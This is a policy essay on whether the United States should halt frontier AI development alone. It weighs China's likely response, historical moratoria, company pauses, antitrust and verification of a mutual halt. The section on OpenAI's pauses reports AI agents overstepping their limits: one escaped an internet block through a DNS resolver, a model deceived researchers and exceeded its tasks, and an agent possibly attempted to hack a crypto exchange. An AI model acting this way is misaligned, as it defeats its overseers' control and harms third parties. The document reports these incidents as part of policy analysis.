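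The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the chip controls are themselves a mistake. It says they have cost chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars, provoked Chinese restrictions on rare earths, and blocked cooperation on AI safety. They may also increase the danger to Taiwan, where the best chips are made, if Beijing believes that American companies are about to reach human-level AI on Taiwanese hardware. The controls do slow China, although the essay takes DeepSeek's success as evidence that they cannot stop it. Chinese executives have repeatedly said that a shortage of chips holds them back, and one told interviewers that the effect of American supply was "huge, really huge". The essay is more convincing about the diplomatic damage, which would matter most to anyone who hoped that an American halt would persuade China to stop as well.

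### Whether China would carry on

All these calculations assume that China would keep developing AI, which it almost certainly would. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and its "AI+" programme promotes AI throughout the economy. Gul (2026) points out in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that China also has dozens of capable laboratories, while the United States has three at the frontier. If one or two Chinese laboratories lost interest or money, others would take their place.

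China's goal is less clear. Alexander calls its strategy "fast follow": stay one or two years behind in models, catch up in chips over a decade, and win by putting AI into factories, drones and public services sooner than America does. He thinks most Chinese leaders do not believe in superintelligence, or they would be more worried about being a year or two behind. He names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as the main exception. Epoch AI's essay cites signs in the latest Five-Year Plan that the government is becoming more interested in human-level AI, and Alibaba's roadmap to superintelligence also suggests Chinese interest in advanced AI.

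In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the race to superintelligence is largely an American story, that there is little evidence that the Chinese government is trying to win it, and that the story could come true if Americans act on it and China responds. According to the Cairo Review, the idea of restricting chips began among people worried about misuse of AI in general and became a policy against China around 2022, with think tanks and AI companies supplying the arguments.

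This is a fair challenge to people who describe Beijing as racing for a decisive advantage, but it is a much weaker argument for a unilateral halt. A country can overtake a rival that has stopped without wanting superintelligence. If it keeps improving its models for commercial reasons, it will be level after seven months. What it does next depends more on its aims. A government content to follow might not pay for the expensive exploratory research that leading requires, in which case Chinese progress would slow near the old American frontier. It might also decide, once ahead, that it wants to stay there.

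Chinese officials have begun to describe the danger in stronger terms. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay is a sign of what the leadership is willing to discuss, and it makes a Chinese slowdown more plausible than it was a year earlier, but it does not commit China to stopping. Chinese companies have also been slower to change. Anthropic reports that, as of last year, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety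 evaluation results.

The official reaction to Amodei's proposal was much cooler. Asked about the calls for a slowdown, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The experts in Qi's article went further and said that both the slowdown and the refusal of a moratorium were ways to contain China. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge.

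Amodei made that reading easy by asking for tighter chip controls along with a slowdown. To Beijing, a plan that slows America a little and forces China to slow a lot looks much like an attempt to stay ahead. A complete American halt would be harder to explain that way, since it would hurt American companies far more than their rivals. But if Chinese leaders share Ma Jihua's doubt that any American company would slow down, they would suspect American laboratories of still training models in secret, and would have no reason to change their own plans unless they could check that the halt was real.

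## Countries and companies that stopped while rivals went on

No country has halted frontier AI development, so predictions of how rivals would respond rest partly on analogy. Governments have stopped other dangerous or disputed work, sometimes alone and sometimes relying on a rival's promise. None of these cases closely resembles AI, but they give some evidence about how often rivals continue and whether the country that stops loses anything it cannot get back.

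### Nuclear testing

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced it would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a long series of tests, so it lost little by pausing. Both countries kept testing. The United States exploded more than thirty devices in the Pacific that spring and summer, and the Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of September.

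A mutual halt began weeks later. President Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva. Britain joined him, and the Soviet Union stopped after two last tests in early November. The three governments had no signed treaty, no inspectors and no agreed definition of a test. At Los Alamos, American scientists secretly ran experiments whose nuclear yield they considered too small to count. Anyone drafting an AI halt will have similar trouble deciding which experiments count as frontier development.

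The halt lasted 34 months. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. By early November it had set off more than fifty, including the most powerful one ever built. A series that large needs preparation, so Soviet engineers must have been preparing while negotiations were still under way. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September but did not begin an atmospheric series until the following April.

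The explosions were easy to detect, because large ones in the air send pressure waves round the world and leave radioactive debris that aircraft can collect. The preparations were much harder to see. In March 1962 President Kennedy said that the Soviet Union had made substantial gains in weapon design, and that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. The United States was still ahead despite those gains. It had many times as many warheads, and it carried out nearly a hundred tests of its own in 1962.

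The three governments reached an agreement despite the broken halt. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Two months later the three governments signed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground, where the governments still disagreed about inspections. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the air.

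The Soviet Union again stopped nuclear testing on its own in August 1985, but gave up after eighteen months, during which the United States had kept testing. It stopped a third time in October 1991, as the Cold War was ending, and this time the United States stopped too, within a year, when Congress imposed a halt on a reluctant administration.

The United States had kept its laboratories and test site, and in 1961 it resumed nuclear testing two weeks after the Soviet Union did. That quick recovery offers some reassurance to supporters of an AI halt, since a country that halted AI would likewise keep its chips and, for a while, its researchers. But the pause in testing lasted 34 months, nearly five times the seven-month American lead in AI, and a training run leaves no fallout for other countries to detect.

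### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons, ordered the destruction of the stockpile and kept only defensive research. He did not make this conditional on what other countries did, and it is the clearest Cold War example of a unilateral halt that a leading country meant to be permanent. His advisers thought biological weapons were unreliable in battle and worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States could still respond to a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

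The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning the development and possession of biological weapons, then expanded its own programme. It ran the programme largely through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the United States was only pretending to have given up biological weapons. The convention did not provide for inspections, which might have corrected each side's mistaken beliefs about the other.

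Outsiders were slow to discover the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, about twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

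The Soviet Union took the lead in biological weapons. Its scientists bred strains that resisted antibiotics, and its factories could make anthrax by the ton. Yet it is hard to find anything Moscow gained. It could not threaten anybody with weapons it denied having, and using them against the United States would have risked nuclear war. The programme's known victims were Soviet citizens. The United States was far behind for two decades and suffered no visible harm, though this was partly luck, because the Soviet lead might have mattered in a war where nuclear deterrence had already failed.

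Both sides of the AI debate can use this case. It is the best precedent for the fear that a rival will sign an agreement and cheat, but it also shows that a lead in a dangerous technology can be nearly worthless. The second point applies less well to AI. A government could use a secret lead in AI to break into foreign networks or design better conventional weapons without revealing it, and an open lead would also help its economy. The United States also gave up biological weapons knowing that it had another weapon that did the same job, whereas it has no obvious substitute for frontier AI.

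### Races against rivals who were hardly racing

The argument that a country that halts AI development will fall behind assumes that its rivals will carry on, and governments have sometimes been badly wrong about that. In 1939 physicists who had fled Europe warned the American government that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The warning was reasonable, since German scientists had discovered fission and Germany controlled uranium mines. But in 1942 the German army concluded that nobody could build a bomb in time to affect the war, and it left German physicists with a modest research programme. At the time, the American bomb effort, the Manhattan Project, was growing into an industry that would employ more than 100,000 people.

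The United States started its atomic bomb project because it feared a German bomb. In late 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little progress the Germans had made. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project soon afterwards, because his reason for joining it had gone. Almost everyone else stayed. By then the project had gained momentum and a purpose other than countering Germany. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the Americans tested their first bomb in July, and they used two against Japan in August.

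After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, some American officials forecast that it would have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the "missile gap". Satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was ahead. By September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers, and even that was too high. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway. Its large lead was one of Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba in 1962, and the Soviet Union then built the large missile force that Americans had earlier predicted.

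These cases support Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning that American talk of a race to superintelligence could create one. They also show that better information may come too late to stop a programme. But governments have also underestimated their rivals. In the summer of 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one that August. Western governments also underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme for years. This history is a reason to check whether fears about China are exaggerated, not to assume that they are. Checking is easier for Chinese AI than it was for German physics, because anyone can download and test most of the leading Chinese models. It is much harder to find out what the Chinese government intends to build next.

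### The American limit on stem cell research

Nobody can know how far ahead the Soviet Union would have been without the test moratorium, because arms races have no comparison group. An American restriction on funding for embryonic stem cell research comes much closer to a natural experiment. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, and researchers obtain them by destroying human embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines (self-renewing stocks of cells) that already existed. Private companies, universities and states could still pay for work on new ones.

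*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated how the policy affected the American position in stem cell research. To gauge what would have happened without the policy, it compared the field with RNA interference, a way of turning genes off. Scientists in the United States had made breakthroughs in both fields in 1998, both were fashionable, and a laboratory could not easily move from one to the other.

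1. They took 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells from a government report published just before the policy, and 51 founding papers on RNA interference.
2. For each year, they counted the later papers that cited this work, and separated those with an American lead address from the rest.
3. They measured how American research on stem cells changed relative to foreign research, and compared this with the same change in RNA interference.

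The last step removes the effect of anything that changed American biology in general, such as the rise of Asian laboratories. In 2002 and 2003, American scientists produced 59% fewer follow-on papers on stem cells, relative to foreign scientists, than their record in RNA interference would predict. The shortfall had been 51% in 2001, when scientists did not yet know what the new president would allow. It was largest in 2003, averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007, and was no longer statistically significant by 2007.

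Money explains much of the recovery. Researchers at the top 25 American universities fell about 33% short on average and then recovered almost completely, while those elsewhere fell 46% short and recovered only partly. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004, had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept the work physically separate from anything federally funded. State funding mostly came too late to start the rebound. American scientists also worked with foreigners who faced fewer restrictions. These joint papers declined only in 2001, while papers by Americans alone fell much further.

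The size of the loss depends somewhat on the comparison. When Furman and colleagues compared against other kinds of stem cell research, the American decline was significant only in 2002 and 2003. They trust that result less, because scientists who gave up on human embryos could move to animal or adult cells, which would raise output in the comparison group. Counting citations of old papers also misses new lines of work. The most important one began during the period they studied, when a Japanese team under Shinya Yamanaka found how to turn ordinary adult cells into cells very like embryonic ones. Japan restricted embryo research too, and the discovery made embryos much less necessary.

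Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted publications up to 2010 and found no significant overall loss after a brief lag. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because only 42 of the 1,847 papers published worldwide on these cells by 2010 appeared in the first five years after the 1998 breakthrough. A bad start therefore hardly affects the American total for the decade.

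The figures for other countries may be more useful for AI, because some governments, including those of Germany, Italy and Japan, restricted the research itself and not just one source of funding for it. The table gives each group's share of the world's papers.

| | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (limit on federal funds) | 34% | 29% | 34% |
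| Countries with constrained research | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |

The constrained countries had less than half the share that their strength in neighbouring fields would suggest. Part of that gap may reflect public disapproval rather than the law, since Vakili and colleagues also counted countries as constrained based on their public debates. But the contrast with the United States is large. People working on regenerative medicine in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance had given them a chance to distinguish themselves.

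A halt in frontier AI would resemble the German restriction more than the American one. American donors could replace federal grants because private stem cell research was legal and fairly cheap. If Congress outlawed large training runs, no donor could pay for them at home, and companies would have to move the work abroad, as some of the biologists did. It is also discouraging that American biologists were far behind for three years and needed about three more to catch up, even in a field where nothing decisive happened during that time. But the United States remained the largest single producer of this research throughout, and its loss of output was temporary.

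### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its own frontier work twice in 2026. The first stop followed the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI discovered on 20 July. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring system alone uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

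The pause was narrow. Smaller training runs and tests continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says the pause did not cover all research or any customer's product. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also slowed work on its next model, Astra, after finding that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. GPT-6 Astra still came out in early September. Customers used it so heavily that OpenAI ran short of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

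The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent that was supposed to have no internet access used a DNS resolver, the service that translates web addresses into numbers, to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models until it had closed the gap and checked the fix by attacking its own system again. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The public learned this only on 23 October, when OpenAI announced that it had tightened security and barred internet access (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

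OpenAI also gave up a product during the second pause. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but confirmed on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. Shelving it was a sacrifice because people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

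Rivals kept working during OpenAI's pauses, as METR's findings about the pace of progress at Anthropic show. But by mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with Anthropic's best model on Epoch AI's index. The two pauses, 25 days in all, therefore did not remove OpenAI from the leading group, though nobody can say how much further ahead it would have been without them.

Almost everything known about the pauses comes from OpenAI. No outsider has confirmed which runs stopped or when, and the company's account may be incomplete. Kahn reports that the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and that OpenAI did not answer questions about it.

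### Anthropic's abandoned promise

Anthropic's written commitment had gone further than OpenAI's. In 2023 it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop while its competitors raced ahead. In its revised policy, the company argues that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In exchange, it promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

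This puts the falling-behind argument into a company's own rules, and the argument has some force. A promise to stop until a safety problem is solved could mean stopping for years, a far greater sacrifice than OpenAI's 25 days. A company that fell out of the leading group would also lose most of its influence on the others. But if every company adopted the new condition, promising to slow down only when it was in the lead, and they were close enough for each to believe that another was ahead, none would ever slow down.

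Chris Painter of METR told Time that the change showed how far risk assessment methods had fallen behind the models, and worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm. Much harsher criticism came in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and its organisers cited the dropped commitment, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Anthropic can answer that an honest policy is better than a promise it would not keep. That is a fair defence of changing the wording, but it also means the earlier promise protected the public less than it appeared to.

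### Why a company's halt differs from a country's

A company that stops alone faces closer rivals than a country does. Its customers can switch to another model within hours, and its researchers can take jobs at competitors nearby. Siddiqui also reports that at a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with other laboratories, presumably for this reason. A national halt avoids this problem among domestic companies, because the law stops them all at once. A country can also protect its lead with export controls, which no company can impose.

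In other ways a company's halt is much milder than a national one. Managers can end it in a day, while a halt written into law might last until Congress votes again. OpenAI's investors kept paying for data centres because they expected training to resume within weeks. The American lead also hardly changes when one American company stops, since the others go on. If all of them had stopped for those 25 days while China carried on without copying anything, a seven-month lead would have shrunk to a little over six. OpenAI's experience is therefore good evidence that a laboratory can stop for a few weeks to repair a fault and remain competitive, but almost no evidence of what a year-long national halt would do.

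### The cases that nobody remembers

The halts that people remember make cheating look more common than it is. People write many books about violations exposed by a nuclear test or a defector, but few about agreements that everyone keeps. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined the genes of different organisms. As far as anyone knows, nobody broke the pause before scientists agreed on safety rules the following year, and few people outside biology have heard of it.

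People also forget cases in which one country halted and its rivals continued but gained nothing. In 1971 Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner, although Britain, France and the Soviet Union were building them and supporters warned that the country would lose its lead in aviation. Airlines flew only 14 Concordes, the Soviet airliner carried passengers for less than a year, and Boeing later sold thousands of subsonic jets.

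Two other biases make restraint look safer than it is. First, some halts may seem harmless only because a rival's cheating hasn't been discovered. In 1988, before the secret Soviet program was exposed, most people would have counted the biological weapons convention as a success. Second, governments prefer to give up things they don't much want. Nixon's advisers doubted that biological weapons were useful, and Congress doubted that the supersonic airliner would make money. American leaders in 2026 believe that AI will decide which countries are richest and strongest, so the small losses that followed those earlier halts are weak evidence of what the country would lose by halting AI.

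## Alternatives to halting alone

If both arguments are sound, a government should act soon and should not halt frontier development alone. It can do both unless a unilateral halt is the only measure that would work in time. That would be true only if pacing left too much danger and a mutual halt were unachievable, either because rivals would refuse it or because nobody could check what they were doing. We can test these claims by asking of each policy how soon it could start, how much of the American lead it would give up and how much danger it would remove.

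### Amodei's plan for pacing

In September Amodei proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators, such as METR, employee-level access so that they can examine training processes as well as finished models. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can check compliance. The steps need not happen in that order, and Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

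On 30 November he turned part of the plan into an outline for a law, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The investor Michael Parekh (2026) describes its five principles in more detail in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

1. Developers assess the risks of every frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
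2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models and can block a release or an internal training run.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
4. Developers wait before they use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
5. An agency blocks the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

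In September Amodei had also considered capping the compute that companies use to make models more capable. He now prefers capability thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer and not just for going slowly. But a threshold doesn't fix how long companies are delayed. They might meet the safety standard in a few weeks, or none of them might meet it, in which case American frontier development would stop while China's continued. The law Amodei proposes could therefore produce a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". His main protection against falling behind in that case is tighter export controls, which would also slow China.

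The effect of a waiting period is easier to estimate. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Suppose a company finishes a better model every four months, and each new model makes its research 20% faster. The company would lose about a week of progress a year with a 14-day wait, and four to six weeks with a wait of 60 to 90 days. If each new model instead doubled the speed of research, the company would lose 3 to 4.5 months a year with the longer wait, a large part of a seven-month lead.

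The wait therefore slows progress only slightly while AI gives researchers little help. It slows progress much more once recursive self-improvement takes hold, which is also when it does the most good. If each model helps to build the next, a 14-day wait still allows 26 rounds a year, while a 90-day wait allows four. Anthropic's 14-day version would do little to stop a runaway loop, but it would give people two weeks to test a new model before it helps to build its successor.

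Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if the safety work was not good enough by then. He called the six-week delay "substantial" in a field where the leading American laboratories are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead China by more than six to 12 months, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If every American laboratory delayed once by six weeks and China carried on, a seven-month lead would shrink by about a fifth. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though they had fallen below their offer price the week before and may have been recovering anyway.

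Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment and security, with over 100 more to follow, and stopped general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei describes these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. That is prudent for a company with competitors, but it means Anthropic could drop these measures, as it dropped its earlier promise to pause.

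How much danger pacing removes depends mostly on what people do with the extra time. In the earlier example, where the danger has an even chance of arriving within 24 months, a year at half speed covers six months of progress, so the chance that the danger arrives during that year falls from 29% to 16%. But if researchers learn nothing useful in the meantime, the danger arrives later and is just as bad.

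### Who would check the companies

Karpf doubts that evaluators can restrain a company that admits them voluntarily. Bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to let them in and can impose large fines. An evaluator with a desk at Anthropic would have neither advantage. If evaluators earned a fifth of what the engineers around them earn, he expects they would soon apply for the engineers' jobs, and if the company's backers paid them properly, they would hardly be independent. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before it collapsed. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

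METR's autumn assessment gives this objection mixed support. METR worked unpaid, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could read. Amodei's November principles partly answer Karpf, because they would make evaluators compulsory and let an agency act on their findings.

Karpf also complains that the plan suits Anthropic, which is harder to fix by redrafting. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so small competitors would avoid the paperwork. But any rule that slows all the leaders equally tends to preserve their ranking, and Anthropic is at or near the top. This is a reason for Congress, rather than the companies, to set the thresholds. It is a weak reason to have no thresholds, because a rule can benefit Anthropic and still make everyone safer.

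Karpf cites Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could already do far more to hold AI companies liable for harm. That could start at once, with no new law and hardly any effect on the US lead in AI. But liability mostly takes effect after somebody has been hurt, so it suits fraud and ordinary hacking better than harm that can't be repaired.

### The antitrust obstacle

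A few hours after Amodei published his November essay, Altman and Brockman published one of their own. They called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and companies would raise those limits only as they proved their safeguards. According to Parekh, they named no role for government and no means of enforcement. Companies would therefore have to agree on the limits among themselves, which is risky under American antitrust law.

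Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. A promise among three AI companies to hold back better models looks much like a promise among three steelmakers to produce less steel, because in both cases customers get less than competition would have given them. Good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that the ban protected the public from unsafe work. Companies that promise one another to go slower therefore risk breaking the law, but they may usually adopt the same precaution independently, agree on technical safety standards, or lobby together for a law.

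*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes four versions of a scheme in which developers test models for dangerous abilities and pause if a model fails. In the mildest version, developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure alone. In the second, they sign an agreement to pause together. In the third, they appoint a single auditor whose findings bind them all, and in the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pauses. Alaga and Schuett consider the idea promising but name antitrust law as an obstacle. The agreement and the shared auditor carry the most antitrust risk. A legal requirement carries the least, because a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with anyone, but it is also the slowest to arrange.

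On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public statements by several executives on the same day are weak evidence of a conspiracy, so the suit may well fail. But it still gives every company's lawyers a reason to advise against discussing the pace of development with competitors.

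Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered the chamber's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, because companies that may lawfully discuss how fast to develop AI could easily go on to discuss prices. Guidance would take only months and would be enough for sharing test results or incident reports, but companies would want firmer protection before agreeing to limit their speed. The government gave medical suppliers such protection during the pandemic, when it used the Defense Production Act to let them coordinate without antitrust liability. Doing the same for AI would require a president who wanted the companies to slow down.

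### An agreement to stop together

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out what a mutual halt would involve. The institute's leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that would eventually include nearly every country and would use export controls, sanctions and, in the end, stronger measures against those that stay out.

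The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is low enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models. The ban would last until researchers had a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, which could take decades.

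A limit on training would not be enough, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much compute as two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, though they dislike this part and say that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

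Verification would involve three tasks that differ greatly in difficulty, and the first is finding the chips. New chips are fairly easy to track because so few factories make them. To find chips already sold, governments would combine sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

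Inspectors would then have to establish whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. In ordinary pretraining, thousands of chips exchange data constantly, while a model that answers customers can run on a few chips at a time, so inspectors could recognize pretraining by the traffic between chips. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish, because a model in that stage spends much of its time generating answers, as it does for customers. Scher and colleagues propose starting with on-site inspectors and later replacing some of them with tamper-resistant devices on the chips.

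Research is the hardest to check, since it can take place on a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to interview them and notice if a group disappears from view. They also propose looking for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs that the agreement allows, because these would be a sign that someone had continued the research.

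### What a country could hide

The table gives a rough estimate of how small a hidden project could be. It assumes that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half its maximum at low precision, and costs about $31,000, in line with the price above.

| Size of training run | Time on 16 chips | Chips needed to finish in a year | Cost of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations (monitoring starts) | 1 week | 1 | $31,000 |
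| 10²⁴ operations (ban starts) | 2 years | 32 | $1 million |
| 10²⁶ operations (threshold in American state laws) | 200 years | 3,200 | $100 million |

The ban would be easy to break. Someone with 32 chips in a rented office could exceed the limit within a year, but the resulting model would be weaker than ones anyone can already download. The last row is more worrying, because Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has written that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less compute than the amount shown there. A site with 3,200 chips would use 4 or 5 megawatts, about as much as a few thousand American homes, and could be mistaken for a small factory. At the price in the table, the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro smuggling case would amount to about 80,000 such chips, enough for 25 hidden sites of that size.

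The calculation somewhat understates how hard cheating is. It counts only the final training run, but laboratories also use a great deal of compute on experiments beforehand. A secret project would also need some of the few people who know how to train a frontier model, and any of them might reveal it. To be worth the risk, the project would have to go well beyond today's frontier, which takes more chips or better algorithms.

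Jason Matheny said in 2023 that a verifiable agreement was "close to impossible". That was easy to defend at the time, because American chip controls were six months old, nobody kept a register of where chips went, and training runs are much harder to detect than nuclear tests. His judgement now looks too pessimistic about the largest data centres, which take years to build and can be photographed by satellites. It still looks about right for hidden sites of a few thousand chips and for research on algorithms.

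Whether such imperfect inspections are good enough depends on how much each side fears being left behind, as Katzke and Futerman's payoffs showed. The agreement leaves existing chips in place, so if it collapsed, the United States could resume AI development with about nine times as much computing power as China. China would therefore have more reason to fear the other side resuming, and might ask for limits on the number of chips as well.

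Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement gives up the American technological lead. Under its terms, the lead would mostly be frozen, since American companies would keep their models and Chinese companies could not lawfully train anything as good. But the lead would be worth less, because the United States could not extend it, inspections might reveal how the best models work, and over decades other countries would probably learn to use their existing models just as well. In exchange, the halt would remove most of the danger from future systems if it held, though it would do nothing about hacking by models already in use.

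The plan also has a deadline, because it controls only training and assumes that no existing model is too dangerous to run. If a model can already automate much of AI research, inspectors must also control how people use it, because it could find better algorithms that make limits on training useless. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed an early-warning threshold for this ability by July 2026. Each year of delay therefore makes a mutual halt more intrusive, which is its supporters' best argument for acting soon.

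### A slower route to 2040

In its July 2026 essay *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, proposes that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*). Several companies in several countries would keep improving their models, slowly and in the open. Kokotajlo, one of the essay's six authors, told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work.

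Openness would make some violations easier to notice, because inspectors would know what normal research looked like. But it would also reveal American methods to China. A follower that can read everything except the weights needs only the compute to reproduce them, so the United States would probably lose more of its capability lead under this plan than under a halt. That loss might be acceptable under the plan, which also aims to spread power over AI among more companies and countries. The plan would be harder to defend to anyone who believes that a narrow lead is the main danger.

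A slowdown is also harder to police than a stop. Under a ban, inspectors who find a large unauthorised training run know that somebody has broken the agreement. If the agreement allows such runs up to a capability limit, inspectors must test each model and judge whether it exceeds the limit, and METR's difficulty with Anthropic's threshold suggests that they would often be unsure. But a country gives up less by agreeing to slow down, so it has less to gain from cheating.

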